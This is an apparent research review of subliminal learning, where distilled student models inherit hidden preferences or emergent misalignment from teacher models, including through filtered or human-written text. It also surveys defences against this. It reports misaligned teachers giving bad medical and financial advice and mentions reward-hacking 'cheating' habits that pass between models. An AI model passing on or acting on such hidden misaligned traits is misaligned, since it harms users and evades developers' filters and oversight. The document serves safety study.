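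For the chess result and the main French result, students learned to match the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position, which carry more information than the text alone. Students trained only on the text needed 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000 to pick up the French rule, and reached 17.0% at best. An outsider who can collect only a model's written answers is therefore less likely to copy this kind of trait.

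### How dependable the effect is

Nief and colleagues called subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA because it disappeared with full fine-tuning. It was also strongest at a middling LoRA rank. The rank is the number of independent directions in which LoRA can change each weight matrix. Feng and colleagues showed that the peak at a middling rank came from using one learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time, and a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time.

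Full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly once there were 500,000 different lists. Repeating 10,000 lists up to 40 times was a poor substitute. Reasoning datasets can be that large, as DeepSeek's was for its R1 students, though the threshold may be quite different for written reasoning. Feng and colleagues also chose the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer in each setting, so their figures don't show how much transfer a typical training run would produce.

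The effect can also depend on the prompt. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers did so in only 12.9% when Nief and colleagues removed the default system prompt it had seen in training. A safety test with the wrong prompt could therefore miss a trait that appears in ordinary use. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that a prompted teacher clearly passed on a simple preference in only one of four models, and failed to pass on the more complex idea that AI is superior to humans.

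### Learning from a misaligned teacher

A model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, tends to behave harmfully in unrelated situations as well. This effect is called emergent misalignment, and Askin and colleagues used it to create misaligned teachers. They trained each teacher on bad answers in one of 12 categories, which combined three domains (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization).

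Each student started as a copy of the original, well-behaved model and learned from its teacher in one of three ways, using 240 harmless prompts on many subjects. In SFT, it trained on the teacher's answers. In the second method, it matched the teacher's probabilities for every possible token at each position in those answers. In on-policy distillation, the student wrote the answers and the teacher only scored their tokens. For the first two methods, Gemini 2.5 Flash removed answers that scored below 60 out of 100 for alignment or coherence. The table gives the average percentage of test answers that were coherent but misaligned.

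| Model | Teacher | SFT | Matching probabilities | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8 | 27.1 | 39.7 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1 | 29.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 46.5 | 26.3 | 36.0 | 36.5 |

On-policy distillation passed on more misalignment than SFT did, even though the student never saw any text the teacher wrote. Filtering the student's own answers before each update made almost no difference. The Llama students, for example, gave misaligned answers 39.6% of the time with the filter and 39.3% without it. The filter removes bad text, but the teacher's scores on the remaining text still train the student to behave more like the teacher.

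The SFT results are weaker evidence of hidden transfer. Many of the prompts asked for advice or tutoring, and a slightly bad answer could score above 60 and stay in the training set. This is less likely with mathematics. Askin and colleagues had misaligned Llama teachers answer the 7,500 MATH training problems and filtered the answers the same way. After SFT on the answers that passed, students gave misaligned answers 25.6% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model and 57.6% for students trained on answers to the everyday prompts.

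Some of the rise from 6.7% may come from fine-tuning on mathematics itself, which also made Yan and colleagues' models less safe. The mathematics set had over six times as many answers as the everyday set, so the kind of text affects how much misalignment a student inherits.

### The teacher decides where misalignment appears

To separate the teacher's effect from the text's, Askin and colleagues had one misaligned model write the answers and another supply the probabilities for the student to match. The table shows how often the resulting Qwen3-14B students gave misaligned answers in four categories.

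| Teacher misaligned on | Text by a model misaligned on | Medical tutoring | Medical advice | Financial tutoring | Sports summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 65.2 | 74.8 | 45.2 | 25.8 |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 61.5 | 76.0 | 42.8 | 26.5 |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 5.0 | 20.8 | 5.8 | 19.5 |
| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 8.5 | 22.2 | 10.5 | 24.5 |

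Changing the writer of the text shifted the rates by about five points at most, while changing the teacher shifted the rate for medical tutoring by more than 50 points. A trait can pass even through human-written text. Students trained to match misaligned Llama teachers' probabilities on the human solutions to 2,000 MATH problems gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time, compared with 28.0% when the teachers had written the solutions.

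Askin and colleagues conclude that misalignment depends more on the task than on the domain. For OLMo students trained by on-policy distillation, the average misalignment rate ranged from 18.4% to 54.5% depending on the teacher's task, but only from 35.3% to 38.0% depending on its domain. Some of the variation across tasks comes from differences between the teachers, since those trained on bad summaries were misaligned only 24.2% of the time.

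The table above also contains an exception. Students of the medical-tutoring teacher did worse at medical advice than at financial tutoring, although only financial tutoring shares the teacher's task. Askin and colleagues suggest that advice and tutoring are closely related because both can involve telling the user directly what to do. A developer who suspects that a teacher gives bad advice should therefore test its students on advice about many subjects and on similar tasks such as tutoring.

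### Attempts to block hidden traits

The best-supported remedy is using a teacher from a different model family from the student. When Dubiński and colleagues trained an Nvidia Nemotron model on the Qwen letter-counter's answers, it scored 9.5%, and its control scored 9.3%. Nemotron could learn the skill, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%. Changing families doesn't always prevent transfer completely, because Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models.

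*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that a hidden preference passed between model families and often survived both filtering and paraphrasing by another model. After training on text from a Gemma teacher, Llama-3.1-8B named Catholicism in 40% of answers about its favorite religion and Qwen3-14B in 12%, compared with none for the controls. Feng and colleagues cite later work that attributes this transfer to faint hints in the meaning of the text. If that is right, the filters missed readable signs of the preference, which is a different problem from subliminal learning in the strict sense.

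Trying to block a hidden preference by keeping the student close to its original weights can strengthen the preference instead. When Feng and colleagues penalized large changes to LoRA students that had barely acquired a preference for cats, the preference became much stronger. They suggest that a hidden preference is a simple change to the model, so a student that can make only small or simple changes is more likely to learn it.

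Kitkana and Arora tested a related method, liminal training, which keeps the student's outputs close to the original model's early in training and then relaxes the constraint. In earlier work, it had suppressed hidden traits in small language models. In the digit experiment, it lowered the student's accuracy only from 55.3% to 49.0%. Removing the trait's direction from each update worked far better, but it requires examples of the trait, so a developer has to know which trait to look for.

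A fault is easier to repair once it is known. Askin and colleagues used an aligned teacher to train already misaligned students on the same everyday prompts. All three training methods brought misalignment close to the original model's level, regardless of which task had first made the student misaligned.

### The cost of a closely matched teacher

A student often learns better from traces that resemble its own writing. *Compatibility Matters* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for on-policy distillation. In a simplified model with two teachers, the teacher whose internal features are closer to the student's produces larger updates at the start of training. But a teacher may be close to the student because both come from the same base model, and hidden traits pass most easily between models that share a base.

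AM-Thinking-v1, the best teacher in Tian, Ji and colleagues' comparison, was close to its student in this way. R1 and its students came from different families, so subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation for the students' safety problems. Subliminal learning is a more plausible risk when DeepSeek merges its V4 specialists into one model. If the specialists and the merged model share a base, a habit of cheating that one specialist picked up during reinforcement learning could pass to the merged model through that specialist's scores, even on harmless text.

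This trade-off may be avoidable, however, because traces can match the student's writing style without coming from a model that shares its weights. A developer could take traces from another family's model and have an unmodified copy of the student reword them. The copy has no trait that the student lacks, and the original teacher doesn't share the student's weights. The paraphrasing results suggest that rewording could still preserve faint hints of a trait in the meaning. If the teacher must come from the student's family, testing the teacher's behavior is a better safeguard than reading its traces.
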